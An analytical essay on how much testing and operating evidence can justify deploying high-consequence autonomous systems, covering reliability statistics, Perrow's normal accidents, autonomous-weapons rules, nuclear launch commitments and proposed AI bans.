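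Defenders of a new system can also reply that nobody has good grounds for confidence in the old one. About 80 years without an accidental nuclear war show only that the annual chance under human control has been below about one in 27. This is a fair point and a reason to want better safeguards, but it doesn't show that removing people would help, especially since people have caught false alarms.

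The second premise follows from the zero-failure bound if operation is the only source of evidence. A system exactly at the limit has a 95% chance of causing at least one mishap during a test of the required length. A town might accept that risk if the mishap were a bruised passenger, but no authority could accept it if the mishap were ten million deaths. Running a thousand copies at once would shorten the test without reducing the risk.

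Engineers can sometimes assess a system without waiting for accidents by counting their precursors, as regulators did with engine shutdowns on twin-engine airliners. For an automatic missile launch system, they could run it in shadow operation, disconnected from the missiles, and record when it would have fired. One false launch decision would be a good reason to reject the system. But 40 years without one would show only, with 95% confidence, that they happen less than once every 13 years on average. Those years might also include few serious crises, and an enemy would have little reason to deceive a disconnected machine. Shadow operation therefore seems unable to provide enough evidence to justify deploying this class of system.

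The third premise is the easiest to defeat, because engineers can often redesign a system so that its safety no longer depends on the unknown failure rate. In the nineteenth century, DuPont's gunpowder mills in Delaware had three strong masonry walls, a flimsy roof and a flimsy wall facing the river. When the powder exploded, the blast went out over the water, so DuPont didn't have to show that explosions were rare. A grid company could confine an AI agent to one district and install simple relays that disconnect equipment before it overheats, whatever the agent commands. Much of the safety case would then concern the relays, which engineers can test thousands of times.

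Without such a limit, the other evidence is weak. The 1993 infeasibility results showed how little development methods, proofs and redundancy add to a claim of extreme reliability. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers AI decisions that risk human extinction, and concludes that the necessary confidence would require both designs that make disaster less likely and strong, independent layers of defence. As the required confidence rises, the safety case must also cover stranger failures, which are harder to imagine in advance.

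Airliners are consistent with the third premise, because the evidence for their extreme reliability came from operation. No test could have established it before they flew. Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* that undetected errors can survive even the most rigorous assessment, because tests and models have inherent limits. But in *The Aviation Paradox* (2016), he holds that we can know how reliable jetliners are, though we can't know this for reactors. The most likely explanation is that airlines have flown similar aircraft for an enormous number of hours and learned from the crashes. Each crash was a tragedy, but it was small enough for the industry and the public to survive and correct the fault.

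The argument against deployment therefore succeeds only for a narrow group of classes. Their worst harm must be too great to risk in a test, its precursors must reveal too little, no independent safeguard can limit the damage, and there must be a tolerable alternative. Because evidence is limited, Littlewood and Strigini conclude that engineers should favour designs that are easier to collect evidence about. A company can often do more to move its system out of this group by simplifying it than by testing it for longer.

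### Perrow's *Normal Accidents*

Perrow reached a similar conclusion in *Normal Accidents* (1984) by asking why complicated systems fail. His model case was the accident at Three Mile Island. Two pumps in the reactor's cooling system stopped. The emergency pumps started, but workers had left the pumps' valves closed after maintenance two days earlier. A relief valve then opened to reduce the pressure and stuck open. A light on the control panel indicated that it had closed, because the light showed only that the valve had received the command to close.

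All four failures happened within 13 seconds. Operators could have handled any one of them easily. Together they misled the operators, who reduced the flow of emergency cooling water as their training required, and over half of the core melted.

Perrow thinks that accidents like this come from two properties of a system:

- **Interactive complexity** means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't immediately understand.
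- **Tight coupling** means that a failure spreads quickly, with little slack and few ways to improvise.

A university is complex but loosely coupled, so staff usually have time to deal with an unexpected interaction between two departments. A dam is tightly coupled, but its failures are easy to understand. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so Perrow expects it eventually to have an accident that defeats its safety devices. He calls such accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent. The two properties also require conflicting kinds of management, because tight coupling needs fast, central control, while complexity needs people on the spot to use their own judgement.

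Waymo's fleet looks loosely coupled on an ordinary day because one stalled car has little effect on another across town. The power cut linked the cars through the queue for remote staff. It also created a loop that few people would have anticipated, in which cars stopped by a fire delayed the crew going to it.

Perrow then sorted technologies by their potential for catastrophe and the cost of doing without them. He wanted to abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power because he thought they had great potential for catastrophe and affordable alternatives. He would restrict some marine transport and DNA research, and would tolerate and improve chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and road traffic. After the Fukushima nuclear disaster, he asked again, in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (Perrow, 2011), whether some industrial systems have so much potential for catastrophe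 that they "should not be allowed to exist".

Using these two measures together is sensible, but some of the results are doubtful. Bhopal happened in the year the book came out, at a kind of plant that Perrow would have tolerated. The case for abandoning nuclear power also depends on what replaces it. As Ohio University's review points out, Perrow's analysis excludes the harm from burning fossil fuels because it is diffuse and comes from normal operation rather than accidents. The smoke still makes people ill, so a fair comparison would include that harm.

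His theory of complexity is also a limited guide to catastrophe. He later said that Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger weren't system accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. An authority therefore shouldn't treat a simple system as safe if its worst failure could kill thousands.

### The reply from high-reliability organisations

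A group of researchers replied that some organisations run dangerous, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets under severe time pressure. Later work added air traffic control, electricity grids and fire crews. These researchers attribute the good results to putting safety first, learning from near misses, having backups, and training people so well that central orders and local judgement can coexist.

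Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, answer that air traffic control and aircraft carriers are neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided it into sectors and kept aircraft far apart. Researchers observed carrier crews in peacetime, when crews can delay or divert flights, and accidents in carrier landings are still relatively common. The same researchers describe people who know "almost everything technical about what they are doing", and nobody can claim to know that much about a large neural network.

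Dulac and colleagues also criticise the definition of high reliability. Under one version, an organisation qualifies if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Yet an organisation with 10,000 dangerous operations a year and no catastrophe in its first year could, by the zero-failure bound, still average up to three catastrophes a year. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared both theories with accidents and near misses in the American nuclear defence system and, according to Perrow's encyclopedia entry, found the high-reliability theory inadequate.

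But Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow is too pessimistic. He assumes that engineers make systems safer mainly by adding backups, which also add complexity. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium added to a Michigan reactor as an extra safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. Engineers can instead remove a dangerous material, separate parts that don't need to interact, or prepare for failures whose causes they can't predict, as a ship's designer does by providing lifeboats.

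This seems the best answer to Perrow. His warning still applies to systems whose owners can't or won't simplify them, and the answer gives owners a better option than promising to be careful. High-reliability research is still useful to a company with a well-understood system, because good habits help people notice when the system starts to change.

### "Not yet" and "never"

The right evidence would remove some objections to a system but not others. One test is whether the objection would remain if the system's record were a thousand times better than that of people doing the same work. Koopman's objection about earthquakes is a reason to wait, since good evidence about a fleet's behaviour in an earthquake would answer it.

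*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a "not yet" rule for a project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do). The project's technical teams would have to present a safety case to its board before passing each predetermined threshold. If they couldn't, either because the system was unsafe or because nobody yet knew how to show that it was safe, the project would stop there. The paper acknowledges that developers may be able to train very advanced models before watertight safety cases for them are possible, which means a "not yet" can last a long time.

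Suppose a court wants to let a machine sentence defendants without a judge, and the machine makes far fewer mistakes than judges do. Someone may still object that a person facing prison has a right to an answer from another person who takes responsibility for the decision. Better accuracy doesn't address this objection, which many people also make to machines that choose whom to kill.

The objection that a machine should never make a certain kind of decision doesn't by itself settle whether to deploy one. If human judges wrongly imprisoned a thousand more people a year than the machine would, those people would also have rights, and someone would have to explain why having a human decide justified the harm to them. Some objections about responsibility also have legal answers. If the worry is that nobody would compensate the victims of a robotaxi crash, a legislature can make the company liable.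 Liability wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks that no machine should decide a prison sentence.

Confusing an objection that means "never" with one that means "not yet" wastes effort. If a regulator has privately ruled out a system but asks for more data, the company may spend years driving miles that can't change the decision. A regulator who is open to approving the system later should name the missing evidence, because otherwise the refusal could become permanent without anyone arguing that it should.

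### Four systems compared

The table applies the variables to four classes. The metro runs on its own enclosed track. The grid agent can switch power lines and power stations without approval, and the launch system fires when its sensors detect an attack.

| | Driverless metro | Robotaxi fleet | AI agent running a power grid | Automatic nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst credible harm | Hundreds of deaths in a crash or fire | Several deaths in a crash, or blocked streets across a city | A long blackout across a country | Many millions of deaths |
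| Reversibility | Easy to stop the service | Easy to stop the service, slower to clear the streets | Hard if skilled staff have left | None after launch |
| Do small trials reveal serious failures? | Mostly | Crashes yes, fleet-wide stalls no | Partly | No |
| Environment | Enclosed and stable | Open and changing | Changes with weather, demand and equipment | A crisis may resemble nothing on record |
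| Adversary | Vandals and hackers | Vandals and hackers | Hostile states | Hostile states |
| Can a person intervene in time? | Usually | Usually, unless many cars need help at once | Often not, since some faults spread in seconds | Not by design |
| Common-cause failure | One line or network | The whole fleet | The whole grid | Possibly the whole arsenal |
| Alternatives | Trains with drivers | Human drivers, who injure many people | Trained staff with simpler automation | Human decisions and weapons that can survive an attack |
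| Who bears the risk | Mostly passengers | Passengers and other road users | Everyone who uses electricity | People worldwide and future generations |
| Reasonable decision | Deploy | Expand in stages and rehearse fleet-wide failures | Not yet, except with strict limits | Refuse |

A good answer to one question can make another matter much less, so the bad entries in each column should not simply be added up. For example, hackers matter less on a metro if a separate braking system keeps the trains apart whatever the main software does. The metro is also close to the "type Z" systems for which an operating record is most useful, while robotaxis share many of the problems of "type A" cars.

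The launch system does badly on nearly every variable, and its usual advantage is speed. Leaders who fear that an attack could destroy their country's weapons before anyone gives an order may think an automatic response would deter it. Missile submarines that can survive a first strike also deter an attack, and they give people time to check the radar. The case against deploying the launch system doesn't depend on the view that no machine should ever make this decision.

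The grid agent is the hardest of the four cases because it could prevent blackouts as well as cause them. A company could first let it advise the control-room staff, then let it control one district with independent relays, while keeping enough trained people to take over. Most of what the company learned about daily operation would be useful. But the company would have little evidence about a coordinated attack or a fault that spreads between districts, so a good year in one district wouldn't justify connecting the agent to all of them.

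## Classes that laws and campaigns seek to prohibit

A law that prohibits a whole class of system is harder to reverse than a regulator's refusal of one company's grid agent, which the regulator can reconsider when the company has more data. Lawmakers also have to describe the class before they have seen most of its members. Governments and campaigners have sought such prohibitions for autonomous weapons, autonomous control of nuclear launch, the most autonomous and capable AI, and certain uses of AI in the European Union. A good operating record would weaken some of their reasons for prohibition but not others.

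### The Red Cross position on weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called since 2021 for binding rules on autonomous weapons. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines them as weapons that select and strike targets without human intervention once someone has activated them. Sensors compare the surroundings with a general "target profile", such as the shape and speed of a type of tank, and a match triggers the strike, so the user doesn't choose the particular target.

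This definition doesn't require a system to use AI. It includes mines, as Porter and colleagues' definition of autonomy did, and guns that automatically shoot down missiles approaching a ship. It excludes drones that only navigate by themselves and software that recommends targets to a person.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban two groups of autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The first is unpredictable weapons, whose effects the user can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Likely examples are some swarms and weapons that keep learning after activation. The laws of war already prohibit weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target, and the ICRC compares using an opaque weapon to firing blind.

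Operational data might show that an opaque weapon rarely hits the wrong target, but the ICRC seems unlikely to accept that evidence alone. It finds it hard to believe that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of a swarm whose behaviour can be predicted only as a set of probabilities. An artillery shell's landing point is also probabilistic, but physics limits how far the shell can stray, and gunners know what widens the spread. A better understanding of the swarm, or a hard limit on where it can strike, would therefore do more to answer the ICRC's objection than a longer operational record.

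The second group is weapons that target people. A person's legal status often depends on intentions and can change within seconds. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it. A civilian who steals weapons from a base can lose legal protection from attack if the aim is to help the enemy, but not if it is to sell them. Countries also disagree on whether a white flag means surrender or a wish to negotiate.

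This is partly a prediction about what machines can do, and it may stop being true, since a modern AI model can use much more context than a fixed profile of shapes and speeds. But the ICRC also considers it ethically unacceptable for these weapons to target people, an objection that evidence of accuracy cannot address.

All other autonomous weapons would face limits on their area, duration and number of strikes, much like a shuttle's operating conditions. They could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as warships, in places without civilians. The ICRC says that armies already use most autonomous weapons roughly this way, with mines as the exception.

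Past bans relied on data to very different degrees. Countries tried in 1980 and 1996 to limit the harm from landmines with measures such as fences and monitoring, before the record of injuries persuaded most of them to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. They banned blinding lasers in 1995 before any army had fielded them, so there was no operational record. The ICRC thinks bans of the second kind have worked best, because no army had to give up a weapon it already relied on. A government that waits for a full record may find that its army is no longer willing to give up the weapon.

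### Testing under Directive 3000.09

American policy treats autonomous weapons mainly as a matter of testing and approval. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each strike. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before troops receive them.

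Testing has to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against enemies who adapt to it. It must also show that the weapon will keep to the intended time and area, or else stop or ask its operator. Scharre (2023), a defence analyst, points out that the earlier version said "ensure", and calls the new wording a softer requirement. The new wording is also more realistic, since no test programme could ensure this. But the policy section gives no number for "sufficient", and testers need to know how much confidence is enough. By the zero-failure bound, 300 test engagements without a mistake would support only the claim that the weapon makes mistakes less than 1% of the time.

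The directive sensibly requires a new review of a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. Officials must also set standards for collecting data after the weapon enters service.

The directive has several gaps. It doesn't require senior review for weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects under an operator's supervision. Breaking Defense reports that the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive reviews "in cases of urgent military need", when there is also little time to find faults safely. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) notes that the directive doesn't bind the CIA, which has played an active role in the use of armed drones. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous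 weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon repeatedly declined to say whether it had approved any weapon, so outsiders can't judge how strict the process is.

According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered that the rules be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. Annual reviews suit a technology that changes this fast. But US senator Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary in a letter that a rapid rewrite could compress testing and weaken commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

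Meanwhile, demand for the weapons is growing. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September the Pentagon announced a command to bring its drone operations together. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a policy that AI vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models. It also reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons.

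### Why peacetime data say little about war

ICRC (2019) notes that civilian safety standards for autopilots, industrial robots and self-driving cars set strict requirements for supervision, predictability and operating limits. In war, autonomous weapons also face hacking, false signals, deception and unexpected interactions with other weapons. ICRC therefore considers them inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

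An autonomous weapon's error rate can be much higher in war than in testing. Suppose a drone that hunts radar trucks picks the wrong vehicle in one of every 10,000 test engagements. In wartime, the enemy learns to confuse it in 5% of engagements, and in those it picks the wrong vehicle 10% of the time. Its overall error rate is then about one in 200, 50 times the rate in testing. The test measurements were accurate, but the tests didn't include an enemy who had spent months studying how to fool the drone.

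War can also change how often the weapon encounters ordinary objects. In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries, which ran largely automatically, shot down a British and an American jet, killing three airmen. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles, while friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights. That is about one mistake per 20,000 friendly flights, and a test with 300 aircraft would have had less than a 2% chance of revealing a fault that rare.

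Data from real wars are more relevant, but many wrong strikes may go unrecognised because the side that fires a weapon often doesn't control the place it hits. If investigators recognise one in five of them, 1,000 strikes with no known mistake support only the claim that fewer than 1.5% were wrong. A good record against tanks in a desert would also be weak evidence of how a weapon would perform in a city, where the enemy may use the same trucks as civilians.

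### Could autonomous weapons save civilians?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argues that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they don't have to shoot first to protect themselves and don't get frightened or angry. The human record is also poor. In a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, fewer than half of soldiers and marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computers correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending.

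The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter many small bombs, treats a weapon's ability to find its own target as a safeguard. The ICRC notes that the treaty exempts weapons with fewer than ten bombs if each bomb detects and strikes a single object and can destroy or deactivate itself. The ICRC counts sensor-fused munitions, which work in much this way, as autonomous weapons.

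These are good reasons to doubt that autonomy always makes a weapon worse for civilians. But Arkin's claim is about future machines, and confirming it would require wartime error rates for both people and machines in similar conditions. Nobody seems to have good figures for either. Total civilian deaths also depend on the number of strikes. If a weapon halved civilian deaths per strike but commanders ordered three times as many strikes, civilian deaths would rise by half.

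The argument works best for weapons with a narrow range of targets, such as radars. The ICRC would restrict these weapons rather than ban them. If machines that target people also proved to kill fewer civilians, the ICRC's legal argument would be much weaker, and the second ban it proposes would rest mainly on its ethical argument.

### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

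The role of AI in that strike is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used…* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

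If Amodei's description holds for Minab, the weapon used in the strike was not autonomous under the ICRC's definition. A treaty containing only the ICRC's two bans would therefore not have covered the strike, even if bad advice from AI contributed to it.

The value of the human decision depends on how people made it. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams worked in parallel around the clock, each could spend about 29 minutes on a target, which might be enough for a real check. If one team approved them all, approval was probably a formality. Investigators could check review times and rejection rates, as with AI agents.

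CSIS would treat the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. This could bring software like Maven under the rules for autonomous weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for a more modest update.

### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that contains the blinding-laser ban. In August 2026 the heads of the UN and ICRC jointly called for binding rules. They considered the convention's November conference "the clearest path available", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

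The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the 128 member states decide by consensus, and that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked the mandate. A group of government experts will instead draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

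The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. But the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate.

The delay gives countries two more years to collect data, but little of it is likely to reach the negotiators, since armies keep their test results and strike records secret. Countries that expect to be good at making these weapons also have a reason to oppose a ban regardless of the data.

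### Nuclear launch

A machine that launches nuclear weapons without a human decision is much easier to define. The case against it is that the evidence needed to trust it cannot be obtained, so no operational record could justify deploying it. It is harder to define what a promise of human control covers.

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a person "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In November 2024 the White House announced that Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

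The 2024 wording is narrower. A country could honour it and still have an AI system combine all the satellite and radar data into a single conclusion for the president. The officers who identified NORAD's false alarms in 1980 could check the sensors separately. A president with five minutes and only the system's conclusion would still make the final decision, but would have no good way to find out if that conclusion was wrong.

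Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI…* (2026) notes that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

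Bessent's version, read literally, covers nuclear launch. But a person can be "involved" without being able to stop a launch, and an unwritten agreement has no exact wording that either side could hold the other to. A written agreement would also be hard to verify, since a satellite can photograph a missile silo but can't show whether the launch software requires a person's approval. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to order retaliation if an attack had destroyed its leadership. By most accounts, a few officers in a bunker still had to take the last step, but the public learned of the system only in the 1990s.

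A promise not to automate launch can help even when nobody can verify it. A government that doesn't want to automate launch gives up little by making the promise, and officers can cite it if a later government proposes automation.

### Fully autonomous agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, ranks agents by how much control people give up. At the lowest level, a model processes text but has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three levels, in ascending order, it chooses between set paths, decides which tools to use and how, and decides whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

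Mitchell and colleagues consider how each level of autonomy affects values such as safety, privacy and accuracy, and conclude that the risks to people increase as they hand over more control. They find no clear benefit from fully autonomous agents that would justify those risks. They recommend partly autonomous agents that people can reliably control, and give the 1980 false alarm as an example of why human control matters.

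Developers could use operational data to test part of this argument, by giving agents at different levels of autonomy similar tasks and comparing how often they do harm. The results might not follow the ranking, because an agent's permissions can matter more than its level. An agent that writes and runs code on an isolated computer may be safer than one that only chooses between tools, if one of the tools can empty a bank account. The results might also differ from the ranking if the person in control has stopped paying attention. The argument is strongest for agents that write and run new code, have wide access, and can't be reliably stopped by anyone.

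The claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit has also become harder to defend now that millions of people use coding agents. These agents write and run new code, so they already fit the literal definition of the top level. Mitchell and colleagues mean agents that do this beyond constraints set in advance, which would exclude many coding agents, but the size of the class then depends on what counts as a constraint.

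### Superintelligence

Other campaigners want to ban AI systems based on their capabilities. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at essentially all intellectual tasks. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Operational data could contribute to that consensus, but during the prohibition it would have to come from weaker systems, which may behave well because they can't yet do much harm.

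Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress in September 2026. It has not become law. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI…* (2026) that the list of traits covers AI that people already use.

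This is a serious objection to the list, but less so to the idea of regulating precursors. If the first superintelligence could be catastrophic, a ban that applied only once it existed would come too late. The law therefore has to cover earlier systems, some of which will be useful and fairly safe. American drug law faces the same problem with pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that people can turn into methamphetamine. Pharmacies may sell it, but only in limited amounts and with a record of the buyer. A law could similarly license systems with precursor traits, and their operational records would affect what each licence allows.

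In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. This ban targets a specific danger, but its scope is still hard to define because AI already writes much of the code at leading companies. Lawmakers would have to decide, for example, whether a model that fixes a bug in its successor's training code is building better AI.

### The EU's prohibited practices

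The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans certain uses of AI but has no general ban based on autonomy. For example, it prohibits harmful forms of social scoring, the indiscriminate collection of face images from the internet to build recognition databases, and most emotion recognition at work and in schools. An employer can break the law by using emotion recognition software that only shows a manager a score, though the same software may be legal for medical or safety purposes.

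The list comes closest to a test of autonomy in its ban on predicting individuals' crimes solely from their profile or personality. The ban exempts software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts. Even this ban therefore depends on the basis for the prediction as well as on whether a person is involved.

A record of good performance would not answer the objections to most of these practices. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced a new prohibition, in force since 2 December, on apps that make fake nude images of people, which would do more harm if the images were more realistic. For emotion recognition, better evidence could resolve the doubts cited in the Act's preamble about whether the technology works, but not the preamble's other objection, which is the power that employers have over their staff.

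Operational data matter much more for the Act's "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use, and report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment. Evidence of poor performance can lead to corrections or withdrawal, while a good record helps justify continued use.

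The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it does not cover autonomous weapons.

### Too wide or too narrow

A ban based on one easily described feature can prohibit safe systems along with dangerous ones. For example, a ban on every weapon that selects its own targets would remove the guns that protect sailors from missiles that arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. Similarly, a ban on every agent that writes and runs code would stop people from using one on an isolated test machine.

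A narrower definition is easier to evade. If the law bans only strikes without human approval, an army can comply by having someone press a button every few seconds. If it bans AI that scores above some threshold on a test, a developer has a reason to train a model to score just below it. A company selling emotion-recognition software to employers can describe it as a safety product. The 1997 mine ban covers mines designed for a person to set off, and countries still disagree about whether it covers anti-vehicle mines sensitive enough for a person to set off.

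Lawmakers can start with a wide ban and add exemptions, as the ICRC's restrictions would in effect do for weapons aimed at warships and radars. They can also start with a narrow ban and extend it. As adopted, the AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether the list of prohibited practices needs changing, and the nudification ban shows that the list can grow. A wide ban seems better when the first evasion could be catastrophic, and a narrow one when the harm is limited and reversible. Somebody still has to judge which systems deserve an exemption, and for most systems that will require evidence of how they behave.
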